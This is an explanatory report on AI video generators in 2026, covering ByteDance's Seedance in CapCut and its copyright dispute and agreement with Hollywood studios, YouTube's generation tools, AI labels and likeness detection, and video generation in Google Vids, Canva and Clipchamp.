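By 6 March nobody had filed a notable lawsuit over Seedance 2.0, according to the European Commission's IP Helpdesk (2026). The Decoder reported one possible reason from the copyright lawyer Andres Guadamuz, who said that ByteDance no longer had a known presence in the United States and so could ignore an American case. A judgment, he argued, would be worth little unless a court could enforce it where the company holds assets. But Disney had already sued another Chinese company, MiniMax.

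The pressure seemed to delay the model's release abroad. On 14 March The Information, a technology news site, reported that ByteDance had paused the global launch. Reuters repeated the report in *ByteDance suspends launch of video AI model after copyright disputes* (2026) but could not verify it. Two days later, sources close to the company confirmed the pause to Caixin for its article *ByteDance Halts Global Rollout of Seedance 2.0 Amid Copyright Dispute* (2026).

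The Decoder's *Hollywood copyright complaints force Bytedance to shelve global launch* reports that, before the pause, ByteDance had planned to sell access to the model through its cloud service in mid-March and to launch a separate consumer app. It then began the rollout with CapCut, less than two weeks after the first report of the pause.

### The release in CapCut, country by country

CapCut's *Unlocking New Creative Possibilities with Dreamina Seedance 2.0* (2026) records a phased release to paying users, beginning in Indonesia, the Philippines, Thailand, Vietnam, Malaysia, Brazil and Mexico. CapCut added more countries in Africa, South America and the Middle East on 25 March, parts of Europe on 28 March, Japan on 31 March and the United States on 7 April. India is not in the initial list or the later updates. No Film School's *Seedance 2.0* reported CapCut's warning that American users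 might have to wait for access even after the announcement.

CapCut added the model to its editing tools, such as AI Video, and to Video Studio, which focuses on generating clips from scratch. The model could generate clips of up to 15 seconds in six aspect ratios. CapCut also recommended it for enhancing or correcting users' own footage, but blocked them from generating video from images or clips that contained real faces. That rule excluded most interviews, video diaries and family films, so early users could apply the model to their own footage mainly when it showed products, places or animals.

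### What changed in Seedance 2.5

ByteDance launched Seedance 2.5 on 31 July 2026 and doubled the maximum length of a single clip to 30 seconds. *One-take Creation, Flexible Referencing* (2026), the launch post from the ByteDance Seed research team, lists the new limits.

| | Seedance 2.0 | Seedance 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip from one request | 15 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Image references | 9 | 30 |
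| Video references | 3 | 10 |
| Audio references | 3 | 10 |
| Editing | Chosen regions, characters, actions or sounds | Also chosen timestamps |
| Extending a clip | Forwards or backwards | Several rounds, up to a few minutes |

Doubling a clip's length roughly quadruples the computation in a standard transformer. According to the Batch article, ByteDance called the Seedance 2.0 architecture "sparse", which usually means the network skips many of the comparisons between parts of the clip, but ByteDance has not published the design.

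Under the new limits, a bakery owner making an advert, for example, can upload photographs of the shop and its bread, a clip with a camera movement she likes, and a recording of the jingle. She then describes the action by the second, as ByteDance's sample prompts do. One for a Peking opera scene has separate camera instructions for seconds 0–5, 6–10 and 11–20. CapCut returns the bakery's advert as a 30-second film with sound. If a loaf changes shape between seconds 12 and 14, the owner can ask CapCut to change only those seconds.

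Like the mask in *VACE*, this protects the part of the video that the user wants to keep. It saves the owner money and effort, because they don't have to risk a good advert on a completely new attempt. But it is much less exact than ordinary editing. TMTPost's *Seedance2.5来了，字节能打败自己吗？*, a hands-on test from a Chinese technology site, reports that timestamps are precise to within one second. At 24 frames per second, an edit could be off by up to 24 frames, while an editor in Premiere can cut at any frame. The tester found the new version's clips longer and steadier but still weak in the details.

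For anything longer than 30 seconds, the user asks the model to continue from the previous clip. In one of ByteDance's examples, a boy runs through a train carriage with a football, and the next clip follows him off the train and into the street. ByteDance claims that characters, settings and style stay consistent over several minutes.

TikTok added Seedance 2.5 to its tool for advertisers on 3 August. Hutchinson (2026), in *TikTok rolls out Dreamina Seedance 2.5*, gives the tool's earlier limit as nine references in total, so some accounts describe the change as an increase from 9 to 50. In October, ByteDance offered a 4K version to 20 studios and directors, according to EconoTimes' *ByteDance Gives 20 Global Studios and Directors Access to Seedance 2.5 4K* (2026).

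American access to Seedance 2.5 in CapCut is uncertain. CapCut's *Giving creators more control with Dreamina Seedance 2.5* (2026) promised the model to subscribers over 16 in Europe, Asia, the Middle East and South America. The same post announced an image model, Seedream 5.0 Pro, for those regions "and the United States", so leaving the United States off the Seedance 2.5 list looks deliberate. However, *Hollywood strikes copyright deal with ByteDance over AI tools* (Sunil, 2026) reported on 18 August that both models were available across ByteDance's apps, including CapCut and the American version of TikTok. The article listed apps, not countries, so it does not establish that CapCut subscribers in the United States could use Seedance 2.5. Africa is also missing from CapCut's list, although Seedance 2.0 had reached it in March.

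ByteDance may release the next version, Seedance 3.0, in late December. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly plans Seedance 3.0 release in late December* (2026) traces that date to a 30 November social media post by Junie Lau, a filmmaker who works with AI. ByteDance had not announced a release date or any features when the article was published on 1 December.

### The agreement with the studios

On 17 August 2026, the MPA and ByteDance announced a memorandum of understanding on AI and intellectual property. According to Knapp's *MPA and ByteDance Introduce AI Guardrails to Protect Intellectual Property on TikTok* (2026), the memorandum covers TikTok, TikTok's American joint venture, CapCut and ByteDance's separate AI generation service, Dreamina. Rivkin, who had complained in February that meaningful safeguards were missing, said months of talks had put "meaningful guardrails" on the models.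 PetaPixel's *ByteDance and Hollywood Reach Agreement Over AI Video IP Rights* (2026) reported that ByteDance had built the protections into Seedance 2.5 before the announcement.

Neither side has explained the guardrails, as The Next Web's *ByteDance signs a copyright pact with Hollywood’s MPA* points out. The deal seems to have ended the public dispute over what Seedance produces. But the press statements by Rivkin and ByteDance's general counsel, John Rogovin, concern safeguards and further cooperation, and do not settle the February accusation about training data, a dispute the deal may have postponed.

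### The safeguards

CapCut's two announcements describe overlapping protections. Most apply wherever CapCut offers the models, but the limit on real faces is an exception, and its current status is unclear.

| Safeguard | What it is meant to stop | Seedance 2.0 (March–April) | Seedance 2.5 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No generation from uploads with real faces | Fake videos of real people | Yes, "in this initial rollout" | Not mentioned |
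| Blocks on protected characters and works | Copyright infringement | Yes | Yes |
| Checks on prompts, uploads and results | Sexual, violent, misleading or infringing videos | Yes | Yes, described more briefly |
| Visible AI label | Viewers mistaking the video for a recording | Yes | Yes |
| C2PA Content Credentials | Loss of information when the file moves to another platform | Yes | Yes |
| Invisible watermark | Users hiding the origin by altering or reposting the video | Yes | Yes |
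| Age limit | Use by younger teenagers and children | Not mentioned | Subscribers over 16 |

#### Faces and characters

The limit on faces applies to pictures and clips that users upload. It would stop someone from animating a photograph of a former partner or a schoolteacher. People like these are much more likely to be victims than Tom Cruise is, and they have no trade association to represent them. The limit also stops users from animating photographs of themselves.

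The rule might not have stopped the clip that started the dispute. If Robinson typed two lines and uploaded nothing, there was no face for CapCut to detect. A filter would have had to recognise the actors' names in the prompt or their faces in the result. CapCut's July post still prohibits the unauthorised use of a person's likeness, but that is weaker protection than software that rejects the upload. ByteDance may have kept the restriction, relaxed it or replaced it with a test of consent. The phrase "in this initial rollout" suggests that ByteDance never meant the restriction to be permanent.

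CapCut promises technology that blocks unauthorised generation of characters and other protected works, along with monitoring, a way to report violations and direct work with rights holders. Blocking a list of names is easy, but a user can get around it by describing a character instead, for example as a tall villain in black armour who breathes through a mask. The software therefore also has to compare the finished video with known characters.

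As part of its general checks, CapCut blocks prompts and source material that break its rules, then reviews the generated video before the user sees it. Reviewing the video should catch some of the requests that sound harmless but produce videos that break the rules. It costs more, though, because CapCut has already paid to generate any video it rejects.

#### Marks

The visible label is for ordinary viewers, while Content Credentials can be read by other platforms' software. CapCut introduced the invisible watermark for videos that people have shared or altered elsewhere, and says it "will help us identify content made with this model". ByteDance can therefore use the watermark to trace a video in a complaint back to Seedance, but it does not help viewers on other sites because only ByteDance's software can detect it. If ByteDance found a match, it could remove the video from CapCut or TikTok,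 but it would have to ask other platforms to remove their copies.

#### Age and payment

CapCut has not explained the age limit in detail. Its obvious purpose is to keep younger teenagers from making fake videos of classmates or generating material unsuitable for them. The limit applies to the person making a video but not to the people who appear in it. Its effectiveness depends on how CapCut determines users' ages, which the July post does not describe. The subscription requirement may help a little, because a person who loses a paid account for breaking the rules has more trouble starting again than one who can register a new free account.

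#### Outside evidence

The evidence that the face limit, the checks on results, the invisible watermark and the age rule work comes from ByteDance itself. CapCut says that an outside company tried to break Seedance 2.0's safeguards before the release, which is known as red-teaming, but its announcement does not name the company or give the results. Anyone with an exported file can, however, check it for the labels and Content Credentials.

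There is slightly more evidence about protected characters. The Next Web's *ByteDance adds watermarking and IP guardrails to Seedance 2.0* (2026) cited tests by unnamed industry observers in March, in which creative prompts still produced "likeness-adjacent" characters that evoked a famous person or character without copying them exactly. The article does not give the number of attempts or the success rate. Some of the results may have been lawful, because copyright does not protect generic character types, such as a villain in black armour.

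Outside assessments of Seedance 2.5 are more favourable. PlayGround.ru's *Seedance 2.5 начал блокировать создание дипфейков Круза и Питта* reports on a study in which the model successfully blocked attempts to use studios' intellectual property. This account from a Russian gaming site is second-hand and deserves limited weight. The MPA's support is stronger evidence. In TechNode's *ByteDance adds AI guardrails after MPA copyright dispute* (2026), the association confirms that ByteDance took its feedback and added guardrails. The MPA had a strong incentive to publicise failures before August, and its members can still look for infringing clips. But the association represents studios, so its approval is better evidence that the guardrails protect characters such as SpongeBob than that they protect private individuals.

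CapCut's safeguards also may not apply to Seedance 2.0 in other companies' products. According to The Batch article, this was unclear in April. Premiere and several generation websites now offer the same model, so a user whose request CapCut refuses could try it there, under whatever rules those companies apply.

### How many people use CapCut

The Next Web wrote in March 2026 that CapCut "reports more than 400 million monthly active users". A few weeks later, The Batch gave a figure of 736 million on mobile. TMTPost's *张楠退场、支颖接棒，字节AI视频从开疆转向兑现*, published on 5 December 2026, attributes the larger figure to a Silicon Valley venture capital firm's January 2026 ranking. It also mentions more than 800 million monthly users in 2024, but that total combines CapCut with Jianying.

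The 736 million figure is an outside estimate for phones and tablets with a known date, while the 400 million figure is the company's own undated claim. CapCut may still be using an old number, or the firm behind the outside estimate may define an active user more broadly. For early 2026, the evidence supports only a range of 400 million to 736 million.

Only a small part of that audience could use Seedance. The Batch wrote that ByteDance had made the model available to "hundreds of millions of users", but the release covered only paying users. TMTPost puts CapCut's revenue from in-app purchases at more than $1 billion in 2025. If a typical subscriber spent $10 a month, $1 billion would correspond to about 8 million subscribers, or about 1% of 736 million users and 2% of 400 million. The estimate is rough, because the $10 is an assumption and some people pay outside the app, but the number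 with access was probably in the millions or low tens of millions.

### Sora and the advantage of an editor

OpenAI instead launched a separate app for Sora in September 2025, which let people insert themselves into short generated videos and share them. The app topped Apple's App Store and reached a million downloads faster than ChatGPT had, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app*. By January its downloads had fallen by 45%. Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026) adds that users' spending was falling too.

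OpenAI announced the closure on 24 March 2026, one day before CapCut extended Seedance 2.0 to more of Africa, South America and the Middle East. OpenAI said that demand for computing power was growing and that the Sora team would turn to simulating the physical world for robotics. The decision also ended a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters for Sora and invest $1 billion in OpenAI. No money had changed hands. Disney had evidently objected to the use of its characters in Seedance without permission, rather than to AI videos of them in general.

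The timing suggests that video generation may last better inside an editor with paying users than in an app of its own, and the costs support this. The Batch article cites reports that Sora had fewer than 500,000 daily users by the end and cost an estimated $1 million a day to run, or at least $2 per daily user per day. CapCut earned less than that per monthly user in a year, if the 736 million figure is right. Daily and monthly users are different measures, but the gap is large enough that ByteDance could hardly have offered unlimited generation to everybody in CapCut. Restricting Seedance to subscribers limited the cost and attached the model to an app that already had a large income.

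Editing software also gives people a reason to return after the novelty of generated video has worn off. Someone who edits a video every week will open CapCut whether or not that week's video needs a generated shot. Sora's users mostly came for the generated videos, and many seem to have lost interest after a few months.

But the comparison involves only two companies, and they differ in more than where they offered video generation. OpenAI was short of computing power and believed it could earn more by selling AI to businesses and programmers, so it might have closed even a moderately successful video editor. ByteDance's separate generation services have also survived. Jimeng, the Chinese one, had 13.5 million monthly users in the first quarter of 2026. However, TMTPost reports that Jimeng and its international version, Dreamina, have had trouble getting people to pay, which it attributes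 partly to skipped frames and distorted characters in longer videos.

Higgsfield, an American start-up, is a better counterexample. It sells access to Seedance, Kling and Google's Veo without making models of its own, and TMTPost's *字节 Seedance 爆火背后，藏着一只 50 亿美元的独角兽* reports a valuation of $5 billion. Higgsfield found customers without an editing program that already had hundreds of millions of users. Paying customers therefore seem to matter more than the editor, which is useful mainly because it brings them.

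Generated video may not be very profitable even when customers pay for it. In September 2026, TMTPost's *AI短剧市场见顶，Seedance开始降价* reported price cuts for Seedance as the Chinese market for AI-made short dramas appeared to peak. In early December, ByteDance put CapCut, Jianying, Jimeng and Dreamina under Zhi Ying, who previously ran TikTok's product and operations, and moved Jimeng's model team to Zeng Yan, who leads Seedance. TMTPost interprets the change as a push to get more people to pay. Seedance has been in CapCut for eight months, longer than the six months the Sora app had been out when OpenAI decided to close it. ByteDance has not published what generation in CapCut costs or how many subscribers use it, so it is unclear whether the feature makes a profit or is subsidized by the rest of the editor.

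## YouTube's video generators and automatic labels

Google develops the Veo and Gemini Omni video models and owns YouTube, where people can use them to generate and publish videos. It also developed SynthID, the invisible watermark in those videos. ByteDance has a similar combination in Seedance, CapCut and TikTok, but CapCut exports files that can be uploaded to any site. A video made with YouTube's own tools can be generated and published without leaving Google's servers, so YouTube can label it without reading any metadata. For video made elsewhere, YouTube relies on uploaders' honesty, on metadata that may be missing and on a detector that makes mistakes.

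### Veo in Shorts and YouTube Create

In September 2025, YouTube added Veo 3 Fast to Shorts, its format for vertical videos of up to three minutes. YouTube's *Unpacking the magic of our new creative tools* (2025) describes it as a custom version of Veo, the model family that Google Vids and Canva also use. It was free, worked on a phone and generated 480p clips with sound, which Shorts had not offered before. YouTube released it first in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. A 480p frame has less than half as many pixels as a 720p one, which shortens the wait and presumably helps YouTube offer the clips for free.

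Over the next few months, YouTube added tools that start from existing photos or videos. Extend with AI generates up to eight more seconds for an existing Short. Photo to video, which YouTube introduced in *Unlocking next level Shorts with new creation tools* (2025), animates a picture from the phone's camera roll. "Make me move", listed in YouTube's *Creator updates*, animates a photo of the user with a preset movement, such as a karate combo, but is not available in the EU or the UK. According to the digital marketing site PPC Land (2026), an upgrade to Veo 3.1 in January 2026 let users combine three uploaded images in one clip.

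YouTube Create is a separate mobile editing app with a timeline. YouTube recommends the app's generator for "shots you didn't get", which is also the purpose of Premiere's Generative Media Tool. The user writes a prompt of up to 900 characters and picks one of 11 styles, with photorealistic as the default. The app generates four still images, and the user chooses one to turn into an eight-second vertical clip. Stills take much less computation than video, so rejecting a bad composition wastes little computation, whereas Premiere charges for a whole clip before the editor has seen any of it. Create can also generate a clip directly from a prompt and up to three reference images.

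### Gemini Omni remixes

Remixing means making a new Short from someone else's. In March 2026, YouTube's *Reimagine* (2026) introduced a tool that turned a single frame from a Short into a new eight-second clip, with up to two of the user's own photos as references. On 19 May, YouTube added a newer model for remixing, Gemini Omni, which can work from up to 10 seconds of the original video.

Suppose a skateboarder posts a Short of a jump in a car park. A viewer taps Remix, then types a prompt, accepts a suggested one or uploads up to three reference photos. The viewer might ask for a 1990s look, or to appear next to the skateboarder. Omni generates a new video and soundtrack, and is meant to preserve the context of the original. Reimagine was a form of image-to-video generation, but Omni's remixes are closer to restyling or object replacement, so more of the skateboarder's performance can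 carry over.

The remix is a separate Short with a link to the source in its player, and the original does not change. YouTube (2026) says remixes also have digital watermarks and identifying metadata. At launch, the feature was free, accepted only English prompts and was unavailable in the EU and the UK.

YouTube allows remixes of eligible Shorts unless the creator opts out. To opt out of video remixes, a creator opens the video's details in YouTube Studio, the site for managing a channel, finds "Shorts remixing" and chooses "Allow only audio remixing". Doing this after publication also deletes existing video remixes. Two weeks before Omni arrived, PiunikaWeb (2026) explained that creators could change this setting for old Shorts in bulk but had to set it by hand for every new upload.

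YouTube's help page also lists only one setting for all visual remixing, although PPC Land thought that YouTube had separated the controls for AI and ordinary video remixes after criticism of an earlier test. A skateboarder who wants to block AI remixes would apparently also have to block people from filming their own reactions beside the original. Only the uploader can change the setting, so a friend who appears in the Short cannot.

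### Avatars and conversational editing

YouTube began rolling out personal avatars outside Europe in April 2026, as Li reported in *YouTube Shorts will use AI to make avatars*, and promoted them again alongside Omni in May. A channel owner aged 18 or over records a "live selfie" of their face and voice. They can then type a prompt and appear in generated clips of up to eight seconds.

CapCut at first blocked video generation from any upload that showed a real face. YouTube instead asks people to record themselves to create an avatar, which makes it harder to make one from a stranger's photograph. YouTube says it may use the recordings, with help from human reviewers, to verify that a real person is giving permission.

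YouTube also says that only the owner can use an avatar to create original videos. Other people can still remix a Short that features the avatar unless the owner has opted out. Deleting the avatar removes the face and voice recordings but leaves published videos and their remixes online. To remove everything, the owner has to delete the videos too.

At its Made on YouTube event on 23 September 2026, the company added another use for Omni. *Made on YouTube 2026* (Stout, 2026) describes a chat feature in Shorts and YouTube Create that trims pauses and reorders clips on request. The feature rearranges recorded footage, so it isn't generative, although the same model also generates video. The event's other AI tools included feedback on unpublished drafts and automatic titles and thumbnails.

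### Checking for SynthID

A video made with an avatar has a visible watermark, a SynthID watermark and C2PA data, and YouTube adds a label. The label is part of YouTube's page and player, so a downloaded copy does not include it. The C2PA data can disappear when another program saves the file. Google designed SynthID to survive such changes, but independent tests are needed to establish how well it does.

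The public has been able to check videos for SynthID in the Gemini app since 18 December 2025. Someone who receives the skateboarding remix in a group chat can save it, upload it to Gemini and ask whether Google AI created or modified it. The check detects only Google's watermark, so it can't rule out that a video was made with Seedance or Kling. It is also of little use to people scrolling through Shorts, because they would have to suspect a video before bothering to test it.

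### How YouTube decides on a label

YouTube has required creators to disclose realistic AI content since 2024. Before May 2026, most labels appeared only in the expanded description. Most viewers never look there, according to The Next Web's *YouTube will now automatically label AI-generated videos*. Videos on sensitive subjects such as elections, wars, disasters, finance and health had a more prominent label in the player.

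YouTube's *Improving AI labels for viewers and creators* replaced this with one prominent format for all photorealistic AI content and added automatic detection. Together with the company's help page, *Disclosing use of GenAI content*, it gives roughly this procedure:

1. During upload, the creator answers Yes or No under "AI use". The answer must be Yes if AI makes a real person appear to say or do something they didn't, alters footage of a real event or place, creates a realistic scene that never happened, or makes music that is the main focus of the video.
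2. YouTube automatically labels videos from its own generative tools. It may also label files that contain C2PA data.
3. If the creator has not answered, and YouTube's systems detect significant photorealistic AI, YouTube adds a label. The creator gets a notification in Studio.
4. The label for photorealistic content goes directly below the player on a long video and on the picture itself in a Short. For animated, unrealistic or slightly altered content, the disclosure is only in the expanded description.
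5. A creator who thinks the label is wrong can select No in Studio, unless the label is permanent.

| Reason for the label | Can the creator remove it? |
|---|---|
| YouTube's systems detected AI | Yes, by selecting No |
| The creator used YouTube's AI tools | No |
| The file contains C2PA data | No, though the May announcement limits this to fully generated content |
| YouTube added the label after manual review | No |

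The automatic system seems better suited to forgetful creators than to dishonest ones. According to the May announcement, it acts when a creator *doesn't specify* whether they used AI, which suggests that falsely answering No could prevent the automatic label. If a label appears anyway, the creator can usually remove it by answering No again. YouTube can still review the video manually. It may also remove videos from creators who repeatedly fail to disclose AI use, or suspend them from the YouTube Partner Programme, through which channels earn money, but these penalties are little threat to somebody spreading a single fake from a new account.

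The detector can mistake real footage for AI, which is a good reason to let creators overrule it. A permanent label on a genuine recording of police violence, for example, could do more harm than a missing label on a synthetic landscape. The Next Web also points out that YouTube did not explain its detection methods.

#### Premiere exports

The two versions of the C2PA rule lead to different results for Premiere exports such as the fishing-town documentary, which has seven seconds of generated video. Under the May announcement, the creator could dispute a label because the film isn't fully AI-generated. Under the help page, which omits the word "fully", the label would be permanent. Taken literally, the help page would also prevent a photographer from correcting an AI label on genuine footage from a camera that signs its recordings. YouTube probably doesn't intend that, but it should clarify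 the wording.

#### What creators need not disclose

YouTube exempts unrealistic content, such as a person riding a unicorn through a fantasy world, and edits that don't mislead viewers about what happened. These edits include beauty filters, colour adjustment, background blur, captions, sharpening and upscaling. Creators may also clone their own voice for dubbing, use AI for scripts and thumbnails, or generate a backdrop that makes a parked car seem to move.

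Some of these exemptions are generous. An upscaler can add skin texture that wasn't in the original footage, and a generated thumbnail may be the only image a viewer sees before deciding whether to watch. YouTube is stricter about places. Its examples of content that needs disclosure include AI footage of a surfer in Maui for a travel promotion, so the documentary's generated harbour shot would need disclosure too. The two seconds added to the fish market probably count as a minor edit, provided they show nothing misleading. Premiere's C2PA data could still trigger a label for an edit the creator didn't have to disclose.

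#### Recommendations and earnings

YouTube says that a label "alone" does not change how it recommends a video or whether the video can earn money, which gives creators less reason to hide their use of AI. Viewers may still skip a video when they see the label, and the smaller audience could plausibly affect later recommendations.

Other rules restrict income from some AI content, even if the label does not. In July 2026, YouTube clarified that three kinds of video cannot earn money: templated content that adds no original perspective, emotionally manipulative or shocking content, and AI characters posing as human experts on subjects such as health or law. In *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026), published on 4 December, YouTube said it excludes fully AI-made tracks from subscription payouts.

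### Likeness detection

Labels offer limited help to a person whose face appears in a fake. Likeness detection lets people search YouTube for AI versions of themselves and ask for their removal. YouTube offered it to members of the Partner Programme in late 2025. YouTube's *Expanding likeness detection to civic leaders and journalists* describes the addition of a pilot group of officials, journalists and political candidates in March 2026. In May, YouTube opened the tool to all creators aged 18 and over. Android Authority reports that YouTube has effectively no strict requirements for who counts as a creator, so an adult with little interest in making videos could probably open a channel and enrol.

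#### Enrolment and matching

To enrol, a person agrees to biometric processing, submits a government-issued ID and records a short selfie video. Verification can take up to five days. YouTube then builds a template of the person's face from the selfie and from videos they have uploaded, and compares it with faces in newly uploaded videos. The system works much like Content ID, which YouTube uses to find copyrighted material. Because YouTube scans each video only once, at upload, a person who enrols after a fake appears may have to find and report it without the tool.

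The scan has to detect everybody's face to find the enrolled ones. YouTube says that it immediately discards data on faces that don't match and that it cannot identify people who haven't enrolled. It keeps an enrolled person's template for up to three years after they last sign in, and deletes it if they turn the feature off. YouTube may use the template to improve likeness detection, but only with separate consent.

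Until recently, the system searched only for faces. At the September event, YouTube said it would add speaking voices later in 2026. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes voice as an additional layer to make matches more accurate. By 4 December, YouTube could also detect AI imitations of singing voices.

#### Removal and disputes

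The enrolled person sees a list of possible matches. According to Search Engine Journal, the list includes each video's title, uploader, upload date and view count. Some matches are real footage of the person. For each match, the person can request removal on privacy grounds, make a copyright claim, or archive the match and leave the video online. YouTube does not grant every privacy request, and it considers whether the video is parody or satire.

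A successful match can have serious consequences for the uploader. As Rijo reported in *YouTube adds 4 dispute categories for AI likeness claims that block videos* (2026), a likeness claim can block a video completely. It does not put a strike on the channel, but it also offers no equivalent of the revenue sharing that can settle a copyright claim. In August, YouTube announced four grounds for disputing a claim:

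- the person gave explicit consent
- the video is parody, satire or in the public interest
- nobody altered the footage or made it with AI
- the person does not appear in it

The same update will show uploaders who filed the claim and whose likeness the system detected. PPC Land had reported that YouTube did not give uploaders the claimant's name. The change makes it easier to contest a mistaken claim, but it could discourage victims of harassment from filing claims.

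Likeness detection gives private adults their own way to find fakes of themselves, which CapCut's agreement with the film studios does not. To use it, they have to give Google an ID and a face scan, and the search covers only YouTube. Children cannot enrol, although they are among the people most likely to be hurt by a classmate's fake. They or their families have to find such videos themselves and use the ordinary privacy complaint process.

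### Promoting AI video and policing "slop"

YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, wrote in his annual letter, *From the CEO* (2026), that more than one million channels a day, on average, used the company's AI creation tools in December 2025. The tools were therefore already popular before Omni and avatars arrived. The figure does not measure how many videos people generated or published, or how often anyone watched them. "AI creation tools" may include some that generate no footage, such as Edit with AI, which arranges a user's own clips into a first draft. The count also excludes video made in CapCut, Premiere or other software, so it can't show how much of YouTube is synthetic.

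The same letter promises to reduce the spread of "AI slop", or low-quality AI content, but Engadget's *Google introduces AI-generated avatars to YouTube Shorts* remarks that YouTube's answer to slop and deepfakes appears to be adding more AI features. In August, Creative Bloq's *If Apple and Spotify are cracking down on AI slop* asked why YouTube couldn't do the same.

Mohan replies that an open platform should not decide in advance which kinds of video are worthwhile. He points out that watching other people play video games once seemed odd and is now mainstream. YouTube would rather use the systems it built against spam and clickbait to limit repetitive, low-quality videos, however they were made. Some people in the creator business also see benefits. In Digiday's *YouTube's AI remix push exposes a looming reckoning for the creator economy*, Jonathan Chanti of Reign Maker Group argues that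 AI remixes could help creators' work last longer and reach more people.

Mohan is right that AI and low quality are different things. A ban on generated video would remove a careful animation along with a thousand copies of the same talking-cat video. But when he compares generated videos with gaming videos, he overlooks the work needed to make them. Somebody had to play and record each game, while a free generator with suggested prompts lets a person make many clips with almost no effort. YouTube is making it easier to make the repetitive videos it says it wants to limit, and it can profit from the extra viewing if its filters fail.

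YouTube has since acted on its promise. The July rules removed one financial reason to mass-produce generic video, and in October the company said that Shorts recommendations would not surface unoriginal content, as Romero reported in *YouTube says Shorts recommendations won't surface unoriginal content* (2026). These measures could work well, but Mohan's letter gives a figure for the use of AI tools and none for the slop that YouTube removes or stops recommending, so outsiders can't tell whether enforcement is keeping up with production.

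Viewers also have little control over how much AI content they see. *YouTube Won't Block AI Content, But You Can Try To Limit It* (Oisin, 2026) offers only partial remedies, such as paying for YouTube Premium to avoid AI-made adverts or limiting time spent on Shorts. YouTube could let viewers hide videos that already have AI labels. This filter would miss undisclosed AI and hide some good work, but viewers could choose whether to use it, and YouTube would not have to judge which AI videos are worth watching.

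## Google Vids, Canva and Microsoft Clipchamp

Several programs now cater for offices, schools and small businesses that need short videos but have nobody whose job is to edit them. Google Vids is part of Google Workspace, the office suite that includes Docs and Slides. Canva is a web-based design program for posters, presentations and social media posts. Clipchamp is the video editor in Microsoft 365, which also includes Word and PowerPoint.

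Users of these programs can start from a document instead of footage. Vids converts a Slides presentation into a video with a script, voiceover, music and animations, and Microsoft's Copilot assistant can do much the same with a PowerPoint deck. Vids and Canva can also generate new footage, but Copilot in Clipchamp does not.

### Google Vids

Google added its Veo 2 model to Vids in May 2025 to generate eight-second clips at 720p (Google, 2025). Google's sample prompts included technicians working on a phone mast, for a safety training module, and coloured dust floating around an aeroplane wing, for a lesson on aerodynamics.

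Users with free Google Vids accounts now get new features sooner than they used to. They waited almost a year for clip generation, which Google opened to everyone in April 2026, but only two months for Gemini Omni. Paying customers got that model on 16 July, and McNeal (2026) reported in *Google's Omni video generator is now free to try in Vids* on 23 September that anyone could use a version of it to make 1080p clips. Oberoi (2026) covered the next version in *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* on 5 November. That version raised the maximum clip length from 10 to 15 seconds, with sound, at no extra cost to Vids users.

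As of 22 November, Google gave free accounts 60 seconds of generated clips a month. GadgetBond's *Google adds Omni 1.2 Flash to Google Vids* (2026) had reported three 15-second videos two weeks earlier, but Google's own page is newer and more authoritative. In April, free users had ten eight-second clips. They now get less footage, but at a higher resolution.

The Workspace Business Standard and Google AI Pro plans each include 500 seconds of clips a month, and the largest personal plan includes 10,000. Tenorshare's *How to Use Gemini Omni*, a software vendor's guide from June, lists AI Pro at $19.99 a month and AI Plus at $7.99. AI Plus includes the same 60 seconds as a free account, so it makes little sense to buy it for Vids. AI Pro is cheap compared with Premiere, where Adobe's $77.99 plan buys about 80 seconds of 1080p video from Google's Veo, although that plan also includes a full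 set of professional programs.

Omni can also edit recorded footage. A shop owner can type a request to change a product's colour, clear a messy background or remove a siren from the soundtrack. At launch, users in the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland, the UK, Texas and Illinois could not use Omni to edit footage made without AI. Google gave no reason, but Texas and Illinois both have laws on biometric data such as face scans.

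More than 7 million people use Vids each month, according to *Introducing Gemini Omni Flash in Google Vids* (Luk, 2026). This figure includes people who only record their screens or trim clips. Google's announcement has no separate figure for the video generator, so the number of people who make synthetic video in Vids could be far lower.

### Canva and Clipchamp

Canva added Google's Veo 3 in June 2025. The Hans India's *Canva integrates Google’s Veo 3 for AI video clip generation with sound* listed the feature as available at launch to Pro, Teams, Enterprise and Nonprofit accounts, with five clips a month. TechBriefly's *Canva adds AI text to video tool powered by Veo 3* (2025) found that a clip took less than two minutes to generate and then opened in Canva's video editor. Users could also add the clip to other designs, such as a presentation.

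In September 2026, Canva's Canva AI 1.0 tool offered eight-second clips with sound or six-second clips without it. Prompts had to be in English, and users could not manually change the sound. Canva also has an older generator, Magic Media, whose clips last four seconds, according to Magic Hour's *Canva AI video*, a June 2026 guide from a competitor. Both generators use the account's general AI allowance, so making many images may leave less for video.

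In Clipchamp, the user instead describes a video, and Copilot writes a script, adds an AI voice and picks stock footage to match. The user can then rewrite the script, change the voice or replace the stock shots. Microsoft's *How to create video with Copilot* stated in May 2026 that Copilot's process generates no pixels, images or video clips, but the result still counts as synthetic media because of its AI voice.

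The stock library limits what Copilot can show. When Microsoft introduced the feature, it said the library held more than 15 million videos, images and audio files, and that the company was exploring generation. A library of that size will have plenty of footage of forklifts, but probably none of a particular company's warehouse. In its review of 2025, Microsoft announced OpenAI's Sora 2 for Microsoft 365 Copilot, outside Clipchamp. OpenAI has since closed the Sora app, so that announcement is not a reliable guide to what Copilot offers now.

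| | Google Vids | Canva AI 1.0 | Copilot in Clipchamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new pictures | Gemini Omni | Veo 3 at launch | Stock library, no generation |
| Longest generated clip | 15 seconds | 8 seconds with sound, 6 without | None |
| Resolution | 1080p | 1920 × 1080 at launch | Does not apply |
| Sound | Generated with the clip | Generated with the 8-second clip | AI voiceover |
| Monthly allowance | 60 seconds free, 500 on Business Standard | Shared AI allowance (5 clips at launch) | Does not apply |
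| Who has access | Free and most paid accounts | Paid and nonprofit plans at launch | Business accounts with Microsoft 365 and Copilot Chat |

### Synthetic presenters

A synthetic presenter is a generated person or character who faces the viewer and reads a script. Google calls these presenters avatars and added a ready-made set to Vids in August 2025. Axios' *Google avatars shake up workplace video making* (2025) warned that cheap video generation threatened the jobs of producers, editors, camera operators and actors. Google recommended the avatars to teams that could not afford professional video, some of which would otherwise have sent round a slide deck. But it also suggested that bigger companies, which do hire crews, use them for first drafts.

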